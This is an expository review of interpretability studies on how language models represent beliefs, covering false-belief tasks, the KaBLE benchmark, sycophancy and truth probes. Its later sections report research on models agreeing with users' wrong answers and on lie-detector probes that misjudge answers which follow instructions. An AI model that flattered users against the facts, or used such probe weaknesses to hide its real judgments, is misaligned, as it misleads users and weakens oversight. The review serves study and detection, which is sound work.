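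The network may share a format across contexts but still form a separate pointer whenever a text contains versions of the same information that it could confuse. For "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", larger models used the same value slot as for her present belief (a transfer of 0.90) but a different router, which had no effect on questions about the present. Early results on beliefs about beliefs suggest the same.

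The same paper also shows why controlling one answer may not mean controlling a belief. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. Directions trained to change the reported colour did so every time but never changed who got the object. Directions trained to change the recipient also worked every time, and changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. Colour and recipient were less cleanly separated in Falcon3-3B. The test did not involve beliefs, but if they work similarly, changing what a model says Sally believes might not change its prediction of where she will look.

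### Beliefs, photographs and copied lists

Sahin and colleagues compared beliefs with things that can also go out of date but don't involve a mind, such as photographs. In one story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. The model must say where Alice would go to find it. In the matched story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the model must say where the picture shows it.

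The third task is in the programming language Python. If `a` is a list, `b = a.copy()` creates a separate list that stays the same when `a` changes, like Alice's belief about the truck after she has driven away. After `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so a change to `a` also changes `b`, just as Alice's belief changes when she watches the truck move.

The researchers ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on pairs of prompts. For each attention head, they took its output at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into the other. They then measured the effect with the score

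s = [f*(c) − f*(t)] − [f(c) − f(t)]

Here f is the model's logit for an answer before the replacement, and f* is the logit afterwards. t is the correct answer for the prompt that receives the replacement, and c is the expected answer if the head carries the property that differs between the prompts. A positive score means the replacement moved the model towards c.

In one kind of pair, the prompts differ in whether Alice's belief is out of date but have the same right answer. Suppose Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in the first story, and sees it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in the second. The answer to both is Elm Avenue. If a head carries the signal "out of date", inserting its output from the first story into the second should make the model favour Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in the second story, even though that answer is wrong in both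 stories. Inserting the output of a head that carries the answer itself should not have this effect.

Heads with this effect were mostly in layers 29 to 35. A second kind of pair changed the answer but kept the status of the belief the same. Using these pairs identified a largely different group of heads, in layers 36 to 46, that retrieve the location. When both properties changed at once, the pattern of scores across all 1,920 heads closely matched the sum of the two separate patterns, with a correlation of 0.980. The two patterns individually had correlations of 0.807 and 0.720. The sum matched equally well in Gemma-2-27B-it, at 0.986, so detecting an outdated version and retrieving its contents seem to be largely separate steps.

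The researchers then compared the patterns between tasks, counting negative scores as zero:

| Tasks compared | Correlation for detecting an outdated version | Correlation for retrieving the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief and code | 0.902 | 0.734 |
| Photograph and code | 0.848 | 0.731 |
| Belief and photograph | 0.757 | 0.974 |

For detection, beliefs resembled code more than they resembled photographs. The belief and photograph stories share a truck, two streets and much of their wording, while the Python programs share none of this, so similar wording is unlikely to explain the overlap.

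Steering gave a more mixed result. The researchers took 22 heads that detect outdated beliefs and, for each task, calculated the average difference between the heads' outputs on the outdated and current versions. They then added each task's average difference to the heads' outputs in every task. The table shows how much each difference affected the answer, relative to the effect of the task's own difference.

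| Task steered | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The direction from photographs changed answers about Alice at least as well as the direction from beliefs did. On the photograph task, however, the direction from code had less than a quarter of the effect of the direction from photographs. The tasks therefore share only part of the signal.

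In every belief and photograph story, the outdated location was also the first one in the text, so the heads might have been responding to position instead of outdatedness. The Python programs could separate these explanations. The heads' outputs correlated much more strongly with the distinction between a copy and a second name (0.85) than with any measure of position (at most 0.21), and the swaps still worked when the answer's position was the same in both programs.

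In another test, the heads registered that a list was a copy even when the item in question had not changed, so "out of date" may not be quite the right description of the signal. The equivalent for Alice would be a signal that her version of events is separate from the real one, whether or not she is mistaken about the truck.

The signal seems to work partly by directing the later heads' attention. When the researchers subtracted it just before those heads, attention moved from the truck's old location to its current one, but only 5.3% of answers about false beliefs switched to the other location. Adding the signal to true-belief stories switched 31.1% of answers. Resetting the later heads' queries undid 21% of the shift in the model's preference in the false-belief stories and 58% in the true-belief ones, so the signal must also affect the answer in other ways.

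Deborah Zaitchik introduced the false-photograph task for children in 1990, and neuroscientists later used it in brain-scanning studies. Sahin and colleagues cite findings that the right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, responds substantially more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs. Many researchers take this as evidence that people have dedicated machinery for thinking about minds, though not all agree. These findings are not directly comparable with the results from swapping, because a scanner measures how strongly a region responds, while swapping measures how a head affects the answer. Still, the overlap in Qwen is not what one would expect from the standard account of the brain.

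### Separate heads for James's belief and the facts

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Mechanist*. They reported in August that Mechanist, a system of AI agents that designs and runs experiments on other models, had found distinct "belief heads". It mainly studied Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose developers also released versions saved during training.

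In one example, the prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. The model then has to say either where James thinks the final is or where it actually is, which is New Jersey. The paper calls the second kind of question "personal belief", because the model has to answer from its own view despite James's. "Reality question" is a clearer name, because the correct answer is the fact.

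The system ranked heads by how sensitive the model's score for the right answer was to their parameters. It then silenced the top candidates by setting their outputs to zero. These are the results for Pythia-1B:

| Heads silenced | Accuracy on the belief question | Accuracy on the reality question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86% | 78% |
| One head in layer 4 | 34% | 71% |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 100% | 21% |

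Each question had two possible answers, so an accuracy far below 50% means the model usually gave the other answer instead of guessing. Silencing random heads changed little, and the model remained almost as good at predicting ordinary text. The results fit those of Steele and colleagues, whose models also switched to the other colour when they lost a router.

The heads became more important as the abilities they support improved. By 2,000 training steps, Pythia-1B answered belief questions well, but its answers to reality questions took longer to improve and did so gradually. Silencing the heads for reality questions removed these later gains.

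To improve answers, the system also used a probe to detect which kind of question the prompt contained, then multiplied the output of the matching heads by a factor greater than one. Accuracy rose by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. An instruction in the prompt to answer with either the fact or the belief added at most 3.1 points. However, the largest gain was in Pythia-410M, the only Pythia model where the search had found no clearly separable heads, so the gains are weak evidence that such heads exist.

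The evidence that any of them is a belief head is also weak. The prompt always stated James's belief outright, so a head could matter just by helping to copy "Los Angeles" from the previous sentence. The most important head was usually in an early layer. In two small Qwen2.5 models it was in the first, where heads receive only the words and their positions, before any layer has computed anything about James. The experiment had no control in which something without a mind, such as a brochure, gives the wrong city. Wang and colleagues provide good evidence that some heads matter more for belief questions than for reality questions, but questions about what the brochure says might depend on the same heads.

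### A few parameters that belief stories depend on

An earlier study, *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), altered parameters instead of activations. The researchers estimated how much each parameter mattered for false-belief stories and selected those that mattered most. They excluded any also among the most important for ordinary text, and replaced the remaining selected parameters with the average of the other values in the same matrix. *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study in August 2025, according to the Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the researchers work.

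Changing as little as 0.001% of the parameters reduced accuracy. Average accuracy on false-belief stories and their controls fell from 61.7% to 49.0% in Llama-3-8B and from 66.9% to 43.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Changing random parameters did not have this effect. These figures probably overstate the damage, because Wu and colleagues reported each model's accuracy at whichever number of changes reduced it most.

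The changes also made most models worse at repeating a passage word for word and at answering general knowledge questions. Wu and colleagues trace this to rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that heads can account for the distance between words. The altered parameters disrupted this, and attention went to the wrong words. Jamba-1.5-Mini, which does not use rotary position encoding, scored slightly higher after the changes.

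To follow a false-belief story, a model must keep track of where each object was and when, so anything that makes earlier words harder to find also makes the story harder to follow. The parameters matter for these stories because they support this general ability to find earlier words, and their small number does not make them a module for theory of mind.

### The case for a general mechanism

The argument that models answer false-belief questions with general-purpose machinery has four premises:

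1. Certain parts of the network affect its answers about beliefs.
2. The same parts have the same role in questions about photographs, lists or paintings.
3. Answering those questions does not require thinking about anyone's mind.
4. No other part of the network does work that only beliefs require.

Swaps, steering and deletion all support the causal role, and a Python list clearly has no mind. Sahin and colleagues provide good evidence that the parts have the same role, and the smaller models in the mental-spaces study provide somewhat weaker evidence. But the role is the same only to a degree. The heads' scores for beliefs and photographs have a correlation of 0.757, which leaves about 43% of the variation unshared, and steering transferred poorly between some tasks.

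The last premise is the weakest. A model could use some of the same heads for beliefs and photographs and still have other computation that serves only beliefs, as Sahin and colleagues acknowledge. The number of heads with a reliable effect gives no consistent sign of such computation. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 49 heads passed the test for detecting outdated beliefs and 19 passed it for photographs, but in Gemma-2-27B-it the numbers were 38 and 47.

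The experiments may also have missed a belief-specific mechanism that acts earlier, because Sahin and colleagues inserted head outputs only at the last token, after the network had read the whole story. By then it may already have computed that Alice did not see the truck move, that the photographer took the picture too early, or that `.copy()` made a separate list. These inferences depend on different clues, even if they all produce the same signal. Working out what Alice could see is perspective-taking, where one would most expect a mechanism specific to minds. Steele and colleagues could not locate this step. The visibility lookback that Prakash and colleagues proposed is a candidate, but the evidence for it comes from stories without photographs or other records that don't involve minds.

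The studies are also hard to combine, because they differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| Study | Main models | Source of the belief | Intervention | Comparison without a mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steele and colleagues, on belief | Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2, 7 to 14 billion parameters | Stated, or inferred from who saw whom | Swapping or deleting a few directions | None |
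| Steele and colleagues, on other contexts | Qwen2.5, Pythia and Falcon3, about 3 billion | Stated | Swapping a few directions | Paintings, the past, hypotheticals |
| Sahin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Gemma-2-27B-it | Inferred from an event | Swapping or steering head outputs | Photographs, Python lists |
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia and OLMo, up to 7 billion | Stated | Silencing or amplifying heads | None |

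The most important difference between the studies is what they change from one prompt to the next. Steele and colleagues and Wang and colleagues keep the text the same and change the question, from what Anna or James thinks to what is true. Their interventions therefore affect which version of events the model reports. Sahin and colleagues always ask about Alice and change the story, so their interventions affect whether her version is the old one or the new one. A network could need one part to select Alice's version and another to determine whether it is out of date.

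This removes much of the apparent conflict. A general mechanism can include separate heads or routers for belief and reality, as long as the ones for belief also handle pictures and brochures. The evidence so far favours general machinery for the later steps, in which the network selects a version and retrieves its contents. There is very little evidence about how the network works out what someone believes from what they saw.

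### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would use one model and put several versions of events in the same story. Suppose a truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and then to Oak Street. Alice sees the truck only on Elm Avenue, and Bob also sees it on Juniper Lane. One security camera records the truck only where Alice sees it, and another records it only where Bob sees it. Questions about each person, each camera and the truck's real location would have the same form and the same three possible answers.

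Unlike the photographs in the existing study, the cameras can miss an event for the same reasons as a person, such as a blocked view. A network would therefore have to work out what each camera recorded in much the same way as what each person saw. Using three locations would also show whether the network has a pointer to a particular version or only a signal to avoid the current one. Sahin and colleagues could not distinguish between these with two locations.

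Researchers could find the heads that matter for the cameras in one set of stories and silence them in another, both at the words that describe who or what could see the truck and at the end of the question. If accuracy fell as much for Alice and Bob as for the cameras, that would strongly support the general account. Heads that mattered only for the people would be evidence for a mechanism specific to belief. That evidence would be stronger if other heads mattered only for the cameras, because otherwise the questions about people might just be harder.

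A simpler version needs no new search, because Wang and colleagues have already identified a single head in Pythia-2.8b that matters for stated beliefs. Steele and colleagues have texts about paintings, dreams and the past that work with the same model. Silencing the head while the model answers questions about those texts would show whether the model uses it specifically for James's beliefs or for anything a text says is true somewhere other than in reality.

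## When a user's stated belief is false

In most of the experiments so far, the believer was a character in a story, but chatbot users often state beliefs of their own. Suppose a user writes, "I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains. Do I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains?" The claim is a myth, but the answer is yes, because the user has just stated the belief. The question requires no perspective-taking or inference, yet many language models answer no.

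*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for such questions, KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version of the study in November 2025. KaBLE starts from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, such as history, mathematics and medicine. Half are facts that the researchers verified with sources like Britannica and NASA, and half are versions made false by changing a detail. Each of thirteen tasks turns every sentence into a question, for a total of 13,000.

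*Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports the published results for 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the user's belief was true to 64.4% when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), newer models were right about 91% of the time on both true and false sentences when asked only whether a sentence was true, so lack of factual knowledge does not explain these drops.

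The drop was much smaller when the believer was someone else. The table shows how much lower average accuracy was for false beliefs than for true ones. "Newer" means GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models.

| Models | "I believe that …" | "Mary believes that …" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newer | 34.3% | 1.6% |
| Older | 38.6% | 15.5% |

On false beliefs alone, newer models averaged 95% for other people and 62.6% for the user.

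### Knowing and believing

KaBLE also tests the verb "know". Since knowledge implies truth, a user who writes "I know that X" when X is false is wrong about their own state of mind as well as about X. According to Dolan, the models rarely pointed this out and instead tried to verify X or just rejected the statement. Their reasoning was also inconsistent when they answered correctly. If James knows that Mary knows X, then X must be true. The models sometimes used this inference and sometimes dismissed what James and Mary knew as irrelevant.

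Listeners also learn something about a speaker's beliefs from a plain assertion. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox, and they usually explain it by saying that asserting something represents the speaker as believing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, whether such sentences make sense. Overall, the models accepted them less often than ordinary sentences and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. In another version, the speaker was a pupil reading the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet and then commenting on it. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off, so most of the models took into account whether the speaker was asserting the words or only reading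 them.

The models may do this without working out what the speaker believes. The researchers asked them what they would say in various situations, and then which situations a speaker of the paradoxical sentence could be in. The two sets of answers did not match. For example, if the evidence showed rain but the speaker believed it was dry, the models answered that they would say only that it was not raining, but also that a speaker of the paradoxical sentence could be in that situation. Haiku and the Qwen models also named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences.

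### Checking the claim instead of reporting the belief

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, took KaBLE's question about the user's own belief and tried it with 18 expressions, from "suppose" to "read online". They tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. For each expression they calculated

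gap = accuracy on true claims − accuracy on false claims

The average gap was 28 percentage points for "believe", 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember", but −14 for "seriously doubt". A user who doubts a false claim is right, so with both "believe" and "doubt" the models were more likely to confirm the user's attitude when it fitted the facts. They responded as if they had been asked whether the user was right.

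The gap for "vaguely remember" is harder to interpret because remembering, like knowing, normally implies truth, so a model has some justification for telling users that they don't remember something that never happened. The user's stated certainty seems to have a separate effect. When users said they were 0% to 80% confident in a claim, the five largest models answered at least 73% of the questions correctly. At 100%, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, while their accuracy on true claims hardly changed.

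The models' reasoning traces often show what went wrong. Gemma 3 12B was told that the user supposed Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. It began, "The question asks if the statement within it is true", corrected both the pope and the religion, and answered no. Another language model sorted 9,000 traces by main strategy, and 42.9% were classified as checking whether the claim was true. On false claims, those traces led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others.

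This could be a mere correlation, since some prompts may both encourage fact-checking and be harder to answer. Nguyen and Salim therefore added one of three instructions to the prompt, which required, permitted or ruled out fact-checking. These are the accuracies on false claims:

| Expression | No instruction | Must check | May check | Told not to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
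| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

All three instructions included a reminder that the question was about the user's stated belief, so the reminder alone cannot explain the gains in the last column, and fact-checking itself seems to cause many of the errors.

However, the right answer to every question in the test is "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" regardless of content would get full marks. Changing the order of the answer options made little difference, which rules out a preference for the first option but not for the word "yes". Questions like "I believe X. Do I not believe X?" would reveal such a bias, and Nguyen and Salim suggest them for future work.

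### Turning down attention to the claim

Nguyen and Salim also looked for the cause inside the models by measuring how much of the attention from the last token of the prompt went to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. For questions about false claims, this share was higher in all ten models when the model answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. The difference was statistically significant in nine of them, even after adjusting for the length of the claim. In the Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, the share averaged 7.1% for incorrect answers and 3.8% for correct ones.

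To test whether this attention causes the errors, they reduced it while the model wrote its answer. For every token of the claim, the researchers replaced s, the query-key score whose exponential sets a head's weight on that token, with

s′ = s + α, where α is negative

Setting α = −2 reduces the weight on the claim's tokens, relative to the other tokens, to about a seventh of what it was. The researchers chose α for each model using 50 questions and tested it on others. As a control, they asked "Is it true that X?", because a model that had only become more likely to answer yes would do worse on this question when X was false.

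In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at recognising false claims fell only from 83% to 80%, so the improvement is unlikely to come from a general preference for "yes". But instructing the same model not to check facts had worked far better, raising accuracy on false beliefs from 51% to 92% in a separate run.

The other nine models gained one point or less, or got worse. Some, such as Llama 3.3 70B, were already so accurate that they had little room to improve, but the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model had plenty and still went from 64.7% to 64.4%, averaged over true and false beliefs. One likely reason is that the intervention still lets the prompt's tokens attend to one another, so the network may have judged the claim false and passed that on to the end of the question before the answer begins. By then, reducing attention to the claim would be too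 late.

### Confusing belief with fact, or one question with another

Models may make errors on KaBLE because they cannot separate what someone believes from what is true, or because they can but answer a different question from the one the user asked.

If models could not separate belief from fact, they should also fail when someone other than the user, such as Mary, holds the false belief. Older models did fail to some extent, but newer ones were right about other people's false beliefs 95% of the time. The experiments on Anna and the cup also suggest that models with 7 billion parameters can select either the believed colour or the real one. An inability to separate belief from fact therefore cannot be the main problem in such models.

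If models are answering a different question, errors should occur mostly in traces that check the claim, depend on whether the user is right, and become rarer when the prompt rules out fact-checking. Nguyen and Salim found all three. Small models made most of the errors that remained after the instruction. With "believe", Llama 3.2 3B reached only 66%, while every model with at least 12 billion parameters reached 96% or more, so the smallest models may have both problems.

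This explanation must also account for why "I" triggers the error and "Mary" rarely does. In conversation, "I believe that the shop closes at five" is usually a cautious way to say that it does, and a helpful listener corrects it if it is wrong. "Mary believes that the shop closes at five" is more naturally a report about Mary. Also, people seldom need to ask what they themselves believe, so a model may treat the question as a request to check the claim. When the question became "Do I *really* believe" the claim, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6%. Dolan presents this drop as a sign of shallow pattern matching, but it also fits this account, because "really" in ordinary English invites the listener to question the belief.

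James Zou, the study's senior author, concludes more broadly in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* that current models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the user. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a lecturer at Toulouse Business School, calls the problem a premature fact check in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*. He thinks a system should first register what the speaker believes and then verify it. Carrasco-Farré's explanation fits the KaBLE results better, but it doesn't refute Zou's. Confirming a belief stated one sentence earlier hardly tests whether a model has a lasting picture of the user, which a tutor would need in Zou's example to know what a student is confused about.

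Neither study shows what the leading closed models do now. The closed models in KaBLE's published results, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7, are old by late 2026 standards, and Nguyen and Salim tested only open-weight ones. It isn't safe to extrapolate from size or release date either. On false beliefs stated with "believe", Gemma 3 27B scored 97%, while the newer and larger Qwen 3.5 model, with 35 billion parameters, scored 33%. With the instruction not to check facts, the Qwen model scored 96%, so it probably can take the question literally but doesn't do so by default.

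### An estimate of the user's beliefs

The best reply to a mistaken user is often something like "Yes, you believe that, but it's a myth." To give it reliably, a model needs to represent both what the user believes and its own judgment of whether the claim is true. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), a small study published on a researcher's own website, looked for both in Qwen3-8B. It used 121 claims, including common misconceptions such as that the Great Wall is visible from space. For each claim, GPT-5-mini simulated users who thought it was true, thought it was false or were unsure. The users conveyed this in their first message, talked about something else for three to six turns, then returned to the topic with a neutral question.

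At the end of that question, one probe predicted the user's belief with 81.7% accuracy on claims not used in its training. Another predicted whether the claim was true with 78.3% accuracy. Classifiers that used only word frequencies reached 57.9% and 54.5%, respectively. Right after the first message, the probe for the user's belief was 93.1% accurate, but the word-frequency classifier reached 86.4% there, so the user's choice of words was usually enough to predict the belief.

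The researcher then blocked attention from the final token to the user's first message and retrained the probes. Accuracy for the user's belief fell to 38–40%, close to the 33% expected by chance, while accuracy for the facts stayed above 80%. The two kinds of information therefore come at least partly from different places. The result suggests that the model looks up the user's belief in the earlier message when the topic returns, rather than carrying it through the conversation, much as a lookback retrieves Bob's drink.

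It's less clear whether the model uses this information. Adding the difference between the "user thinks it's true" and "user thinks it's false" activations to the residual stream did not reliably change the replies, and swapping activations had no consistent effect. The average cosine similarity between the directions for different claims was only about 0.15, where 1 would mean the same direction. Steering with one vector requires a direction that works for all the claims, while a probe can combine many claim-specific cues. The interventions may have failed for that reason or because of a bug, which the researcher suspects in the case of the swaps.

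Other work on "user beliefs" studies what a model believes about the user, rather than what the user believes. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to read and rewrite the traits a model infers about its user. When they changed the intent the model had inferred, its willingness to fulfil the same request also changed. This is good evidence that models use some representation of the user, but a model could infer that someone's intentions are harmless without representing any of their beliefs.

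### Adopting the user's belief

Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth, looks like the opposite of the KaBLE error. A sycophantic model gives the user's belief as its own answer, whereas a model making the KaBLE error substitutes its own view of the facts for the user's belief.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models with roughly 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions along with a user's opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The opinion was always wrong, and the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. Whether users called themselves beginners or experts changed this rate by at most 4.4 points in any model. Grammatical person mattered more, with agreement 13.6% higher on average when the expert spoke in the first person than when the prompt said "they believe". *SWAYed by False Premises*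 (2026) cites other experiments in which first-person wording also increased sycophancy.

Models are thus worse at reporting a false belief, and more likely to adopt it, when the user states it in the first person. The studies used different models and tasks, but both errors could have the same cause. The model may treat "I believe that X" as a claim about X rather than as information about the user, and so accept or reject X without separating the user's belief from its own view.

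To find where the user's opinion changes the answer, Wang and colleagues converted the residual stream at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B into scores for the four options. The scores with and without the opinion were similar in the first ten layers. They separated between layers 16 and 19, after which the user's answer led. With the opinion in the prompt, the model did not clearly prefer the correct answer at any layer, even before the user's answer led. Swapping activations changed the answers in both directions, but in Llama the researchers did this at layer 32, the last one. The residual stream already contains the answer by then, so the swap shows little about how the opinion had its effect.

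### Flattery or updating

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to training on human ratings, because people prefer answers that agree with them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much of it happens when models misapply a useful behavior, revising an answer in response to new information. They took questions that two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) had answered correctly, added claims for a wrong answer, and varied who made them. The models followed users somewhat more often than neutral third parties, but followed experts, reference works and software tools far more often than users. When the user and a more reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

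If agreeing with the user were a way to gain approval, the models should agree less when the user cannot see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. However, the models were always told that their score depended only on being correct, which may have weakened any tendency to please the user.

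Models that are less swayed by users also tend to be less swayed by good evidence. When the suggested answers were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's answer 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would score much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but partly because it seldom adopts a suggested answer from any source.

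The two behaviours also share some of their machinery. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers estimated how much each weight w supported sycophantic answers from

−w · ∂ℓ/∂w

Here ℓ is the model's loss on such an answer, so a high value predicts that setting w to zero will make the answer less likely. The researchers set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, after excluding those that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. Sycophancy decreased, even with new questions and wordings, and scores on general tasks changed little. But the models also became less responsive to reliable sources, including when those sources were right. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples gave 70% to 85% of the same weights, so the overlap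 between the weights for sycophancy and those for reliable sources is substantial but far from complete.

Sycophancy may not have a single mechanism either. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in to the user on facts and on opinions. The steering vectors for the two were similar in Gemma-3-12B (cosine similarity 0.84) but not in Llama-3.1-8B (−0.11). The vectors come from activations at the end of replies in which the model had already agreed or disagreed, so they describe the model's agreement, not its estimate of what the user believes.

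None of these experiments measured both the model's estimate of the user's belief and its own verdict on the claim while it was giving in to the user. The verdict should stay the same if the model is only flattering the user, and change along with the answer if the model is updating. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an experiment in which two language models worked together on a task and one model's assertion shifted the other's internal representation of whether a claim was true. This suggests updating, provided the representation reflects what the model treats as true.

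## Telling what a model treats as true from views it attributes or voices

To find out whether a model has changed its verdict on a claim or is only flattering the user, researchers need to read that verdict from its activations. They usually look for a truth direction, a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. *Not One Belief*, by Duc-Vinh Tran, shows how this method can mislead. Tran trained a probe to distinguish Qwen2.5-7B's correct first answers to trivia questions from its incorrect ones, then applied it later in the conversation. When the user asked again and the model kept its wrong answer, the probe's score, which should be higher for correct answers, rose on 79 of 80 questions. It also rose when the model switched to the correct answer. The score seems to have tracked the answer the model was keeping rather than the truth. The pattern did not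 hold up on new questions in four other models, so similar probes may track different things in different models.

### Finding a truth direction

The simplest method starts from a list of short statements, half of them true ("Paris is in France") and half false. Researchers run each statement through the model, record the residual-stream vector x at the last token, and subtract one average from the other:

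θ = average x for true statements − average x for false statements

The projection θ·x gives any new statement a score, with higher scores meaning "true". Logistic regression, which also produced the probes for Noor's belief, is the main alternative. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that directions found using one set of statements generally worked on others. Pushing activations along these directions made a model more likely to call a false statement true.

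A probe has to be trained on statements whose truth is settled and that the model probably gets right. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that many other properties coincide with truth on such statements, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A probe that tracked one of these properties instead of truth would score just as well. In their earlier work, probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

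True statements are also usually more likely as text, and a chatbot that states them is usually doing what its developers want. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, wrote three tests that reverse these associations:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so another wrong answer becomes the likelier text.
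- Persona belief: the model plays a character who privately believes something false, for instance that 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt doesn't tell it to voice that belief.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for the answer in square brackets. The wrong answer has them and the right one has round brackets.

The table shows results for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a probe that always scores the false answer higher gets 0.

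| Training data | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain true and false statements | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as chatbot replies | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Statements as replies, plus answers the prompt forces to be wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

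On the compliance test, most of the older probes were almost perfectly backwards. They scored an answer as true when it followed the instruction, even if the arithmetic was wrong. The last row shows the researchers' own probe, which was trained on data that broke the link between truth and obedience. Its perfect scores are therefore partly by design, but they show that the activations contain a direction that distinguishes the two.

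### A method that learned Alice's opinion

All of these probes need labels, and people can only label statements whose truth they already know. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to do without labels by using the fact that someone who thinks a statement is probably true should think its negation is probably false. Burns and colleagues argued that few properties other than truth would behave this way.

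CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). It normalises the activations for the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, to remove the obvious difference between the two words. Then it trains a probe p, whose output is between 0 and 1, to minimise this loss over all the questions:

L = Σ { [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}² }

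The first term of the loss is zero when the probabilities for "Yes" and "No" add up to one. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, which would make the first term zero but give a loss of 0.25 per question. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" has a loss of 0.01. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so researchers decide that afterwards using a few known answers.

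Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss doesn't single out knowledge. Any rule h that assigns 1 to some questions and 0 to the rest, even by coin toss, achieves the best possible loss. If p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the first term is [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is zero. A second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. Replacing p with 1 − p on any set of questions reverses the probe's answers there without changing the loss, provided the second term treats high and low probabilities alike, as in the version the researchers used.

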